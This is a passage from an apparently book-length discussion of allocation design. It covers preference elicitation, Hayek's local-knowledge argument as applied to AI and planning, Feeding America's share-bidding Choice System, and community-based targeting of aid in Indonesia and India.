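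The district planned to replace citywide choice with zones. Children would choose among the schools in the zone where they live, and the district would draw each zone to reflect the city's mix of incomes, races and levels of English. The redesign was still under way when the study of preference languages appeared in 2023. Families would have fewer schools to research, so taking part would require less effort. Zones would also limit how far families could sort themselves by race and income, although they could still do so within a zone. Some families would lose access to schools they wanted, so the district had involved parents in defining the zones.

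### Preferences that adapt to poor options

A more radical objection is that people may stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Elster, the theorist of local justice, illustrated it with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Suppose a food pantry has had no freezer for ten years. Its manager no longer thinks about frozen food, and ranks tins first even after a donor offers a freezer. A system that learns from her rankings will keep sending tins and record her as satisfied. If poorer pantries have adapted the most to going without, the system will give them the least and still score well on its own objective.

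Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who argue against taking preferences at face value under structural inequality, because unequal power shapes what people want in areas such as work, care and speaking up for themselves. If these scholars are right, more accurate elicitation would make an unjust allocation easier to defend, because its designers could show that people had asked for it.

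The evidence from San Francisco mostly shows people who couldn't act on their wishes, rather than people whose wishes had changed. The mother without a car, for example, didn't say that she had come to dislike the school up the hill. Designers can often tell these cases apart by asking what a person would choose if the obstacle were gone, for instance if a bus ran to the school. A family that changes its first choice was constrained by transport. A family that keeps it may have adapted to the obstacle or may prefer the local school, and its answer doesn't show which.

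### Standards in place of preferences

Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They add that theories of rational choice leave open which preferences are morally acceptable. They propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

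For a kidney program, such a standard might say that a patient's criminal record never counts, no matter how many survey participants would count it. A school district could commit to a minimum level of integration and let families' rankings decide everything else. Robertson and colleagues (2023) similarly say that decision-makers may want to enforce certain principles even where some stakeholders disagree.

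The proposal works best for deciding what may count at all. It is less helpful with a weight such as λ, because somebody still has to choose a number. Negotiation also gives more influence to people with more time and confidence, and it needs a rule for ending the discussion if no agreement emerges. Negotiators would presumably also want to know what people prefer, so elicitation would still be needed, although standards would limit how preferences are used.

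### Better answers without overruling people

One way designers can improve the preferences people report is to give them better information. Robertson and colleagues cite experiments in which information about schools changed how people ranked them. However, in the cities they studied, online information seemed to suit better-off families, so adding more of it could widen the gap between those families and poorer ones. The researchers recommend one-to-one help from people whom families already trust.

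Repeating questions corrects slips well but does little for indecision. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match the usual one about 95% of the time. For someone who leans only 55% one way, the figure rises to just 57%. Asking every question three times would triple the work, so a designer with 50 comparison queries might instead repeat a few hard ones a week later, which would at least show how far to trust the other answers.

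If people could abstain, the form would not record indecision as a preference. An early version of the kidney survey's interface had a "flip a coin" button, but the researchers did not use it for the survey. People abstain for different reasons, so the survey would have needed several buttons. "These patients are equal" would support a lottery, "I need to know more" would indicate a need for better data, and "nobody should decide on this basis" would be an objection to using that patient feature at all. People might also use such buttons to avoid difficult judgements, which are the ones designers most need.

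Supporters of deliberation argue that surveys ignore how people revise their views as they learn. They propose bringing small groups together with experts to discuss the trade-offs. A change of mind that follows from reasons, like those in the kidney interviews, seems a better guide to what people want than an answer that changes without explanation. Simulations can inform such discussions. In 2014, a doctoral student used them to show San Francisco officials that putting local children ahead of children from underserved areas would make access less fair, and the officials rejected the proposal.

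In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. Making consultation feel fair also carries a risk. Robertson and colleagues note that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision when they think the process was fair, whether or not the outcome is.

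All of these remedies leave the final answer to the person being asked. Discounting that answer because it seems adapted, biased or ill-informed is riskier, since designers usually know less about people's lives than the people themselves do. The parent council objected that the system pushed underserved children out of their communities to find a good school, and it asked the district to create strong programmes in those children's own neighbourhoods. A designer who looked only at the rankings might see Black families choosing local schools with low test scores, decide that they had lowered their expectations, and give their rankings less weight. If designers suspect that people have adapted to poor options, they can improve the options and ask again.

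## The argument that designers cannot collect local knowledge

Asking people again helps only if their answers reach the program in time and in a form it can use. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central decision-maker can fully manage this, because much of what it needs to know is known only to people on the spot. He was criticizing plans to run a whole economy from one office, but his point about knowledge applies to any program that allocates goods from a database.

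### Hayek's argument, step by step

Hayek grants that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best allocation would be a problem of pure logic. An allocation system's optimiser solves that kind of problem. His objection concerns where the facts come from, and people now usually state it in four steps:

1. The relevant facts are dispersed among many people, each of whom knows only a few of them.
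2. Many of the facts concern a particular time and place, and soon change.
3. Some of what people know cannot be put into words.
4. Therefore no centre can compute the best allocation from given data, and decisions must be left to people who know the circumstances.

Hayek illustrates the first step with ordinary examples, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover a shortage, and a shipper who fills half-empty vessels. He accepts that a group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge. In a kidney exchange, experts know which blood types are compatible, but perhaps only a patient's clinic knows that she has a fever today.

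The second step of the argument is that statistics don't give designers this local knowledge. Totals change slowly even when the details change every day, and compiling them means treating different things as the same. A record of 500 kg of vegetables may include potatoes that will keep for a month and salad that won't keep past tonight.

Hayek's 1945 essay does not contain the third step. It makes the weaker claim that local knowledge cannot enter into statistics, but a manager can still say that her freezer broke this morning. In a 1952 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek writes that a merchant's knowledge cannot be "formulated in generic propositions", which does not rule out particular statements. The stronger idea is tacit knowledge, a term associated with the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*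 (Martinelli, 2024) describes it as knowledge that can be inarticulate, implicit or subjective, such as a person's practical sense of their own abilities.

Hayek's conclusion is also weaker than the fourth step. He writes that local knowledge is useful only if decisions are left to the person who has it "or are made with his active coöperation". A charity that calls a pantry before sending a van has that cooperation. His argument is therefore strongest against systems that rely on old records.

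People on the spot know their own circumstances but not what is happening elsewhere. Hayek argues that prices give them the information they need. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise on it, even though few of them know about the mine.

### When pantry B's freezer fails

Suppose the van is carrying frozen meat, and the weight on driving time, λ, is 0.01. Pantry A scores 0.10 and pantry B scores 0.50, so the program sends the van to B. But B's freezer has failed, and its staff will have to throw the meat away. The program records a success worth 0.50, but the drive meets no need, so the correct score is 0 − 0.30, or −0.30.

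The program could lack this fact for any of four reasons.

| Obstacle | What happened at pantry B | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | The charity never asked pantries about cold storage | Add a question |
| The form had no place for the answer | The manager could tick "freezer" or "no freezer", but could not say that the church next door has room for two crates | Add a text box, and have a person or a language model read it |
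| The answer went out of date | The manager truthfully reported a working freezer in January | Ask before each delivery, or install a sensor |
| The person could not state it | The freezer is running again, but the manager has a feeling that it won't last the night and cannot explain why | Let her refuse the load |

The first obstacle is a design fault that one added question can fix. The second takes more work, because somebody must convert a sentence about a church into a limit of two crates before the optimiser can use it.

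The third obstacle, that local facts change, takes a lot of work to remove. Suppose 100 pantries each report 20 facts, and each fact changes at random about once a month. If managers fill in the form weekly, about 11% of the answers, or more than 200 of the 2,000, will be out of date on average. A daily form would cut that to under 2%, but every manager would have to answer 20 questions a day. It would make more sense to ask only about facts that could change that day's delivery.

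Even the fourth obstacle doesn't always prevent a good decision. The manager can refuse the meat without giving a reason, much as people can answer a comparison query without knowing their own weights. But her refusal applies only to this delivery. A program could learn to predict her refusals only if its data included whatever she is reacting to, perhaps the sound of the compressor.

Most of what matters in this example could be said in a sentence, and the same is true of Hayek's idle machine and surplus stock. For a charity, the main difficulty is probably getting this information in time, and knowledge that nobody can express is a smaller one.

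### Lange's planning board

Hayek joined a dispute that Ludwig von Mises had started in 1920. Mises argued that without private ownership of machines and raw materials there would be no market prices for them, so planners could not tell the cheapest way to produce something. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) traces the main socialist reply to Enrico Barone, who showed in 1908 that planners could in principle calculate an efficient plan.

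Oskar Lange turned this into a procedure in 1936. A planning board would set prices for the means of production, raising them where there was a shortage and lowering them where there was a surplus. Consumer goods and labour would still have markets. This proposal answers much of Hayek's first step, because the board does not have to collect local facts. Factory managers would use what they know when they respond to the prices. The board would only have to see what ran short and, like Hayek's users of tin, would not need to know why.

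Course Match also finds its prices by trial and error, and its success shows that useful prices don't have to come from a real market. But its task is easier than that of Lange's board, because the courses are fixed and the students' scores don't change while the program searches. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, the Austrian economists replied to Lange that Barone's model took efficient production methods as given, whereas firms discover them by competing.

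Lange later suggested, in a passage that Martinelli quotes, that a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". That speed helps with the arithmetic, but it would not correct the record that lists pantry B's freezer as working.

### Hurwicz's two questions

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for founding mechanism design theory, made the dispute more precise by asking how much people have to communicate and whether they will tell the truth.

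Hurwicz compared procedures by the size of the messages that people must exchange. He and later researchers showed that, under standard assumptions such as divisible goods and no economies of scale, no procedure that reaches efficient allocations can use smaller messages than a competitive market does. This supports Hayek's view that prices reduce how much people need to know, but the view may fail where those assumptions do not hold. Kidneys and school seats, for example, are indivisible, and Nisan and Segal's result on bundles shows how much communication allocating indivisible goods can require.

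Hurwicz's approach also makes the designers' task look less hopeless. A centre needs only the messages that determine the allocation, so the charity needs to know whether pantry B can use this load today but doesn't need a full inventory of B.

Hurwicz proved in 1972 that, in a simple economy where two people trade two goods, no strategy-proof rule can always reach an efficient allocation that leaves both at least as well off as before. The incentive to misreport therefore affects markets as well as planners, although it is small for a single trader in a large market.

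B's manager may know that the freezer has failed and have a form for reporting it, but keep quiet because the charity drops pantries without cold storage. None of the four obstacles covers this case. Asking more often would not help, but it might help if the charity promised not to drop a pantry for reporting a fault.

### What sensors and machine learning can collect

One reply to Hayek is that technology now collects knowledge that was once available only locally. According to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, has predicted that access to data will greatly enlarge the planned economy over three decades.

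*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues more carefully that AI makes local knowledge easier to transfer, because programs can read old records, learn from recordings of skilled workers and find patterns no person has noticed. It also argues that AI lets a headquarters process more information. An internet-connected thermometer could report B's broken freezer before the manager arrived for work.

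Their model is about whether a headquarters or its local managers should own assets such as the ovens in a chain of cafés. Owners have more reason to invest effort, and an oven is worth little to someone who doesn't know the neighbourhood's tastes. If that knowledge cannot be transferred, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, and managers have less reason to learn what customers like when they don't own them. Local ownership is then better, as Hayek would expect.

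If the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and coordinate the cafés. Let *g* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let *a* be the share of that value, before coordination, that the manager could obtain without headquarters. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can process information from K of them, central ownership is better whenever

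g > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 20 cafés and *a* is 0.2. To meet the formula's condition for central ownership, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 4.9 if headquarters can process only five cafés, but by just over 1.2 if it can process all 20. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better when *g* is lower. The model also treats knowledge as either wholly transferable or not at all, whereas a pantry manager has some of each kind.

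The evidence comes mostly from retail, where companies could collect some apparently local knowledge decades ago. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a central system that told each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That is weaker evidence, because large firms can grow for many reasons and may still let local managers decide.

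Retailers also have an advantage over food charities because their sales records show what customers chose to buy. A pantry often takes whatever arrives, so its delivery records are a much poorer guide to what it wanted.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may remain better in rare situations with little data, for unusual preferences and in turbulent periods, but they expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy. However, when they quote Hayek's sentence about leaving decisions to the person with local knowledge, they stop before "active coöperation". This omission matters for allocation systems because it leaves out the option of a central decision-maker consulting that person before deciding.

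*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published reply, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could pass that knowledge to local managers and make them more independent. A pantry with a good forecast of next week's donations might need less direction from the charity. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

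Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner that had imperfect information about demand with a simulated market in an economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss across ten test economies was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner, which used a table of how industries depend on one another, while the market's firms did not. In a representative case, about 41% of sectors had no firm. Even a better-designed simulation could not include knowledge that nobody can write down, because the programmer has to write down every fact in the simulated economy.

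### What more data would leave out

Phelan and Wenzel (2023) asked in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* whether planning could replace markets if there were no limits on the volume, speed and variety of data. They concluded that it could not, because markets do more than gather dispersed information.

In the Knowledge Problem essay *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation, which processes data, from economic calculation, in which people judge what they would give up to get something. She argues that the data come from those judgements, so a computer still needs people to make them. She quotes an earlier paper by Phelan: "Humans tell the AI what to care about."

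Better technology does not remove this difficulty. Even if sensors reported the state of every freezer, λ would still have to come from somebody's preference.

A charity can supply the missing value without a market by asking its stakeholders who should be served first, and a market price would not express their view on this. Dapprich and Greenwood also think the Austrian economists declared victory too early. They regard it as an open question whether planners can reproduce what markets do, because the answer depends partly on what computers become able to do.

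### When local judgement does worse

Local knowledge can also be less useful than other information. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, accepts Hayek's case for prices but thinks Hayek overvalued intuition. Computers overtook the best chess players, fast trading programs displaced traders who relied on instinct, and baseball teams began to judge players by detailed statistics as well as by watching them. Epstein concludes that local knowledge has to compete with other kinds of information, and that nobody can know in advance which is better. Decentralisation doesn't require relying on intuition either, since a local manager can use a formula.

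The test on 412 Food Rescue's past donations supports him, since the program spread food more evenly than dispatchers who knew the recipients. A dispatcher can know one pantry well without having a good overview of all 380.

People can also use local knowledge to serve narrow interests. Epstein comes close to this point when he discusses officials who allocate goods through hearings. The parties tell the officials what the officials want to hear, false figures are hard to detect, and the slickest presentation often wins. A pantry manager is in a similar position to these parties when only she can observe the facts. If she says demand will double next week, the charity cannot easily tell whether she is drawing on experience or trying to get more food.

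This suggests treating her claims differently depending on whether they would leave other pantries with less food. The charity can accept a refusal without proof, because the refused food becomes available to other pantries. A request for a larger share would take food from them, so the charity should check it where possible.

### Goods that are not sold

The problem Hayek described arises with organs and school seats as well as with tin, because the relevant facts are just as dispersed as in a market and some change just as quickly. Many proposed kidney exchanges fall through after the program has selected them. In San Francisco, a mother could not use the ranked school lists to report that she was unable to manage a steep walk in the rain.

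His remedy is harder to apply here because nobody pays for these goods, so people on the spot can't learn about needs elsewhere from prices. If a shop offered its surplus yoghurt to whichever pantry called first, pantry A could take it without learning that B needed it more. Someone has to pass that information on. The usual alternatives to a central program are a queue, a committee or a dispatcher with a telephone, and these lack prices too.

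Other signals can convey some of the information that a price would. Long waiting lists and large numbers of first choices show that something is scarce, but not how badly each person needs it. They can also mislead, as when pupils leave a popular school off their lists because they expect a rejection. Real prices would mislead too, because a high bid for a kidney would reflect wealth as well as need. Artificial money removes the effect of wealth. Course Match uses it, and some food banks let pantries bid with it. But it still shows only what users want for themselves, so the charity would have to collect priority judgements separately.

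*The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation* (Karadimas, 2023) extends Hayek's argument to preferences that people don't express in markets. Governments often estimate these with standard measures, such as quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life and give less weight to years in poor health. Karadimas argues that people's choices don't always fit such measures. This is a good reason to be careful with any ready-made need score.

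He also argues that no technology could give planners full access to local knowledge, because data only represent circumstances that people on the spot observe directly. This seems too strong as an objection to allocation systems. A phone call from pantry B also only represents the circumstances there, but it would be enough to redirect the van.

### Knowledge and politics

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes Hayek's argument as a diagnosis about knowledge and a claim about institutions. One can accept the diagnosis without accepting his case for markets. Hayek wrote that the dispute was about who should plan, since everyone who decides how to use resources is planning in some sense. He was arguing against one plan for a whole economy. A charity that schedules its own vans is one planner among many, so his argument doesn't show that it should stop using a program to schedule them.

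Better technology would not settle the political question either. Pałka (2020), in *Algorithmic Central Planning*, argues that Hayek's claim about knowledge depends on the state of technology, and that planning might one day be more efficient than markets. People who now favour markets for both efficiency and freedom would then have to decide which matters more to them. Similarly, if the charity's sensors and forecasts came to predict pantry B's needs better than its manager could, the charity would still have to decide whether she may refuse a delivery.

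## Letting participants act on what they know locally

When pantry B's manager refuses a delivery, the charity benefits from her knowledge without having to collect it. The largest anti-hunger organisation in the United States goes further by leaving most decisions to its food banks. It guides those decisions with prices, as Hayek recommended, but does not charge the food banks money for food.

### Feeding America's queue

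Feeding America receives surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and passes it to about 210 regional food banks, most of which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue Feeding America used until 2005 and the system that Prendergast and a committee of food bank directors, staff and academics designed to replace it.

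Each food bank had a Goal Factor, which was roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. Feeding America called the food bank that had been offered the least food relative to its Goal Factor. That food bank had four to six hours to accept a truckload, which it had to collect at its own expense. If it refused, it still lost its turn, because Feeding America wanted to clear donors' warehouses quickly. Calling food banks one at a time was so slow that only about ten could consider a load before it went back to the donor, according to Altmann in *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*.

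The queue achieved its stated objective almost exactly. A food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more pounds of food. But the objective treated all pounds as equal, and Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. The committee kept returning to the example of the Idaho Food Bank, which was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

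Some food banks were "food rich", with many donors nearby, and others were "food poor". Feeding America suspected which were which but had no data good enough to justify treating them differently. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) explains that Feeding America decided against letting food banks buy what they needed with money, because they would have had to raise it and those in the neediest areas might have raised the least.

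### Bidding with shares

The replacement, called the Choice System, uses an artificial currency. It works in four steps:

1. Feeding America gives each food bank a starting balance of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor.
2. It lists the available truckloads online, about 50 a day, at least two hours before bidding closes at noon or 4 p.m.
3. Food banks submit sealed bids. The highest bidder gets the load and pays what it bid.
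4. At midnight, Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to their Goal Factors.

Suppose three food banks have Goal Factors of 1, 2 and 2, and spend 6,000, 4,000 and 0 shares in a day. The 10,000 shares are returned in proportion to their Goal Factors, as 2,000, 4,000 and 4,000. The first food bank ends the day 4,000 shares down, the second is level and the third is 4,000 up. A food bank that sees nothing it wants therefore gains spending power for later. The total number of shares stays the same from day to day, but if the supply of food grows by 5%, Feeding America increases the shares by 5% too, so that past prices remain a useful guide to bidding.

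The auction is not strategy-proof because winners pay their own bids. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid, but the committee preferred a rule that everyone could understand immediately.

Many directors distrusted markets altogether. One committee member, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The committee found that the directors mainly feared large food banks would outmanoeuvre small ones, so it added several protections. Bids were sealed, so nobody gained by watching the screen until the last minute. Small food banks could bid jointly for a truckload or borrow shares to buy something expensive, and any food bank could ask a Feeding America employee to bid on its behalf. Bids could also be negative, so a food bank could earn up to 2,000 shares by taking a load that nobody wanted.

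Small food banks used credit widely. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids involved borrowed shares. Food banks used delegated bidding only to cover directors' holidays, and none ever appealed to the committee that Feeding America set up to hear claims of unfairness. Prendergast considers this strong evidence that the system did not harm small food banks. It is some evidence, but the appeals committee consisted of three food bank directors, and a director might be reluctant to ask colleagues for a larger share of a fixed supply. Arnold, at least, became one of the system's keenest users.

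### What changed after 2005

The prices showed that treating all pounds of food as equal had been very wrong. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks responded by buying very different things. Prendergast divides food into cheap and expensive kinds and compares what an average food bank would have received under the queue with what food banks bought.

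| Average per food bank, million pounds a year | Cheap food | Expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Food-rich food banks, bidding | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food-poor food banks, bidding | 2.30 | 0.51 |

Prendergast classes a food bank as food rich if it bought more expensive food than average, so the direction of these differences follows from the definition. Their size is more informative. Food-rich food banks gave up almost seven pounds of cheap food for each extra pound of expensive food.

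The table also assumes that all food banks spent the same proportion of their shares, but food-rich food banks left more of theirs unspent, which lowered prices for the others. When this is taken into account, food-poor food banks got 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than they would have under the queue. Feeding America had wanted to help food-poor food banks for years but could not reliably identify them, and it eventually helped them by letting food-rich food banks stop buying.

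The final version of Prendergast's study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million by choosing food closer to home. Small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

Altmann used a different model and more detailed data, including losing bids. He estimates that the Choice System raised welfare by an amount equivalent to a 17.1% increase in the quantity of food, and made about 85% of food banks better off. Both studies' estimates depend on inferring food banks' needs from their bids, so they are not fully independent, but it is reassuring that the two methods give gains of similar size.

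Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds, from a base of 200 to 220 million. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks themselves, which could now sell surplus food to one another for shares. Feeding America could also accept donations it would once have refused for fear of not placing them in time. However, there was no comparison group, and Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans about two months after bidding began, may have increased donations independently of the Choice System. The evidence that the system increased supply is much weaker than the evidence that food went to different places.

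### What a bid shows

If Feeding America had sent out a questionnaire asking who wanted more cereal, most food banks would probably have said yes. A bid is more informative because a food bank that spends 5,000 shares on cereal can no longer spend them on pasta or nappies. An article published by Chicago Booth, Prendergast's business school, calls this trade-off the most basic trick of markets.

A bid also reflects facts that nobody has to report. A food bank director can consider a full freezer, a lorry under repair and a donation due on Thursday, and enter one number. Altmann found that food banks became less likely to bid on a type of food just after winning a load of it, which is consistent with their running out of space.

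Feeding America could have done nearly as well with an annual survey if food banks' needs changed slowly, with some always lacking fresh food and others always having too much. In his 2016 draft, Prendergast attributed more than 80% of the gain from reallocation to lasting differences between food banks, but in his 2017 article he said that much of the system's value came from temporary rebalancing. Altmann's estimates support the later view. He attributes 72% of the long-run variation in bidding to changes in food banks' stocks, most of which an annual survey would miss. He had to infer those stocks because he could not observe them.

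Food banks also make better use of their local knowledge when they can see many loads at once. Altmann simulated a system that allocated each load on arrival to the food bank that valued it most. Welfare was about 12% lower than under the Choice System, because food banks filled their storerooms with food they quite liked and had no room when something they badly needed arrived.

A survey would still reveal some things that bids do not. A bid combines all of a food bank's reasons in one number, so a low bid for milk could mean that its clients have plenty or that it has no refrigerator. A charity with money to spend on refrigerators would have to ask food banks whether they need them. Directors place the bids, and they may be wrong about what clients want.

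### Why equal currency does not settle who deserves more

In November 2025, a food bank in Missouri wanted a truckload of baby formula, which was scarce because a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that usually supply it. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) reports that the load went to a food bank in New York for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. The Missouri food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares.

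The result shows that the New York food bank was willing to give up a great deal for the formula, but not that babies in New York needed it more. A food bank that serves more poor people receives more shares, but a truckload is the same size for everyone, so a large food bank can outbid a small one for a single load even if both have the same number of shares per client. Credit only partly solves this problem.

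Feeding America makes a priority judgement before anyone bids, when it decides how to distribute shares. The Goal Factor gives each food bank about the same number of shares per poor person. Suppose two food banks each serve 10,000 poor people, but the first is next to a cannery and the second has no donors nearby. They receive about the same number of shares, although the second has a stronger claim to help. The second benefits if the first leaves shares unspent, but the first doesn't have to.

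The committee considered reducing the budgets of food banks in areas with many food producers, but kept finding exceptions, such as a food bank that was close to a major distributor but still short of food. It settled on a 10% tax on food that food banks sold through the system, reasoning that any food bank with food to sell probably had enough. This is a clever way to identify well-supplied food banks by their behavior, though it also slightly discourages them from offering their surplus.

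Equal budgets would be no more neutral than these, because choosing them means judging that everyone has an equal claim. That may be right for students choosing courses, but it is plainly wrong when one food bank serves a city and another serves a small town.

### Asking villagers who is poor

Another approach is to let people use their local knowledge to judge who should get priority. In many poor countries, governments cannot check incomes, so they decide who gets aid with a formula that predicts a household's consumption based on things officials can see, such as its roof and whether it has a motorbike. Neighbours may know better, since they would notice if the owner of a good house had been too ill to work for months, but they might also favour their friends.

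Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared the two approaches in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each. The programme paid about $3, once, to a fixed number of households in each neighbourhood. The researchers assigned one of three methods at random:

- Officials visited every household, recorded 49 indicators and applied the formula.
- Residents ranked all households from richest to poorest at a meeting.
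- Residents held the same meeting, and officials then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments.

At the meetings, a facilitator hung a string across the room and held up two cards, each with the name of a household. Residents said which household was better off, and the facilitator attached the cards to the string in that order. He then placed the other cards one by one, much as the course-allocation program in an earlier section sorts schedules. The meetings took an hour and 40 minutes on average.

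The researchers had already surveyed households' consumption and counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

| | Formula | Residents' ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or wrongly left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households that were left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
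| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

All three methods missed about half of the poor. The formula's indicators explained only 48% of the variation in consumption on average, so it was bound to make many mistakes. Residents did slightly worse than the formula overall, mainly because they included more households just above the poverty line, but they were at least as good at finding the very poorest. In simulations of a larger programme, the choice of method made no significant difference to poverty.

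The design may have understated the formula's accuracy, because every method had to pay a fixed number of households in each neighbourhood. The formula, unlike the residents, can also compare households in different neighbourhoods. Alatas and colleagues calculate that it would have been six percentage points more accurate than the residents if it had been used to make those comparisons.

Residents nevertheless much preferred the ranking. It led to 60% fewer complaints than the formula, and neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call it appropriate. But in the household survey, people were no more satisfied with the combined method than with the formula alone, perhaps because officials could still overturn the meeting's decisions.

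### Mistakes or a different idea of poverty

Alatas and colleagues tested several explanations for the residents' extra errors. They limited half of the meetings to a few people chosen by the neighbourhood head, to see whether local leaders were helping their friends. The error rate was the same as at open meetings, and leaders' relatives were less likely to get money than under the formula.

Tiredness made residents less accurate. The facilitators drew the cards in random order, so the researchers could compare households considered early in a meeting with those considered late. Residents were more accurate than the formula at the start of a meeting and less accurate by the end. A shorter meeting that considered only doubtful cases might therefore have been more accurate than the formula.

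The main explanation was that residents defined "poor" differently from the government. They considered widows poorer than their consumption suggested and took account of a household's ability to earn. Their rankings also matched how people rated themselves and one another in a separate survey more closely than the formula's did. Errors in the table are departures from the government's definition of poverty, and some were deliberate.

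Whether they were also mistakes depends on who has the right to set the objective, and more accurate data would not settle that. A government that pays for a programme to raise consumption can reasonably object if the money goes to households that consume more. The residents can reply that a widow is still poor even if her brother's help lets her eat adequately this month.

People had little reason to cheat when only $3 was at stake. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues examine two later programmes with larger payments. In one, chosen households received almost $1,000 over six years, and residents could add names to the formula's list or remove them. The households they chose consumed about 10% more than those the formula chose in other villages, but people were again more satisfied with the process. However, they wanted to change the final list as much as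 people in the formula villages did, so the higher stakes may have left more of them disappointed with the result.

The other programme used village committees and public meetings to distribute pandemic aid to more than 8 million households, with little outside supervision. The chosen households consumed about 13% more than those a simulated formula would have selected. But the simulation used data from just before the pandemic, whereas the government's records dated mostly from 2015, so the villages would probably have compared better with the formula the government could actually have used in 2020. In both programmes, villages gave extra weight to widows and to people who had been ill, and did not appear to discriminate against households from other districts.

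### Asking entrepreneurs about their peers

Neighbours can also judge who would make the best use of money. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank one another and gave cash grants at random, so they could check the rankings against the results. The study covered 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods of the city of Amravati, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*.

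On average, a grant earned an extra 9.4% a month, which is the return to expect if recipients are chosen at random. The estimated return was between 24% and 30% a month for people whom their peers had ranked in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

This kind of knowledge seems hard to obtain in other ways. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) are testing peer information in a government programme in Ghana. They say that earlier attempts to use programme data to predict which entrepreneurs would succeed were largely futile, even with machine learning.

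The rankings became less reliable when they could affect who got money. People distorted their reports and tended to favour family and friends. Hussam and colleagues found that simple measures could correct this, such as having people give their rankings where others could hear them, or making small payments for rankings that agreed with the community's consensus.

Suppose Meera's report can raise her cousin's chance of a $100 grant by five percentage points. The favour is worth $5 to him and probably less to her, so a bonus of a few dollars for matching the consensus may be enough to keep her honest. For a $1,000 grant, the favour would be worth $50 to him, and the bonus would have to rise too. These bonuses therefore cost least when the grants are small or when many people rank each candidate, so that one report makes little difference.

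Bonuses that reward agreement discourage favouritism, but they also discourage people from reporting unusual knowledge, which may be what the designers hoped to collect. If most people in a neighbourhood wrongly believe that women's businesses do not grow, someone who knows of an exception earns more by repeating the common view. Larger bonuses would make this problem worse.

Public reporting may also explain why favouritism was not a serious problem in Indonesia. Anyone who placed a rich relative at the poor end of the string would have had to do it in front of the neighbours.

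### When dispatchers have the final choice

An override is a human decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue chose from the program's twelve suggestions, so they could use facts missing from the data, such as a pantry closing early that day, without entering them into the program. The shortlist also limited the influence of old habits, because even a dispatcher who always picked the most familiar name would be choosing among twelve recipients that the stakeholders' models favoured.

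It did not eliminate those habits. If the dispatcher always chose the nearest of the twelve, driving distance would count for more than the stakeholders had decided, and no one could tell from the program's weights.

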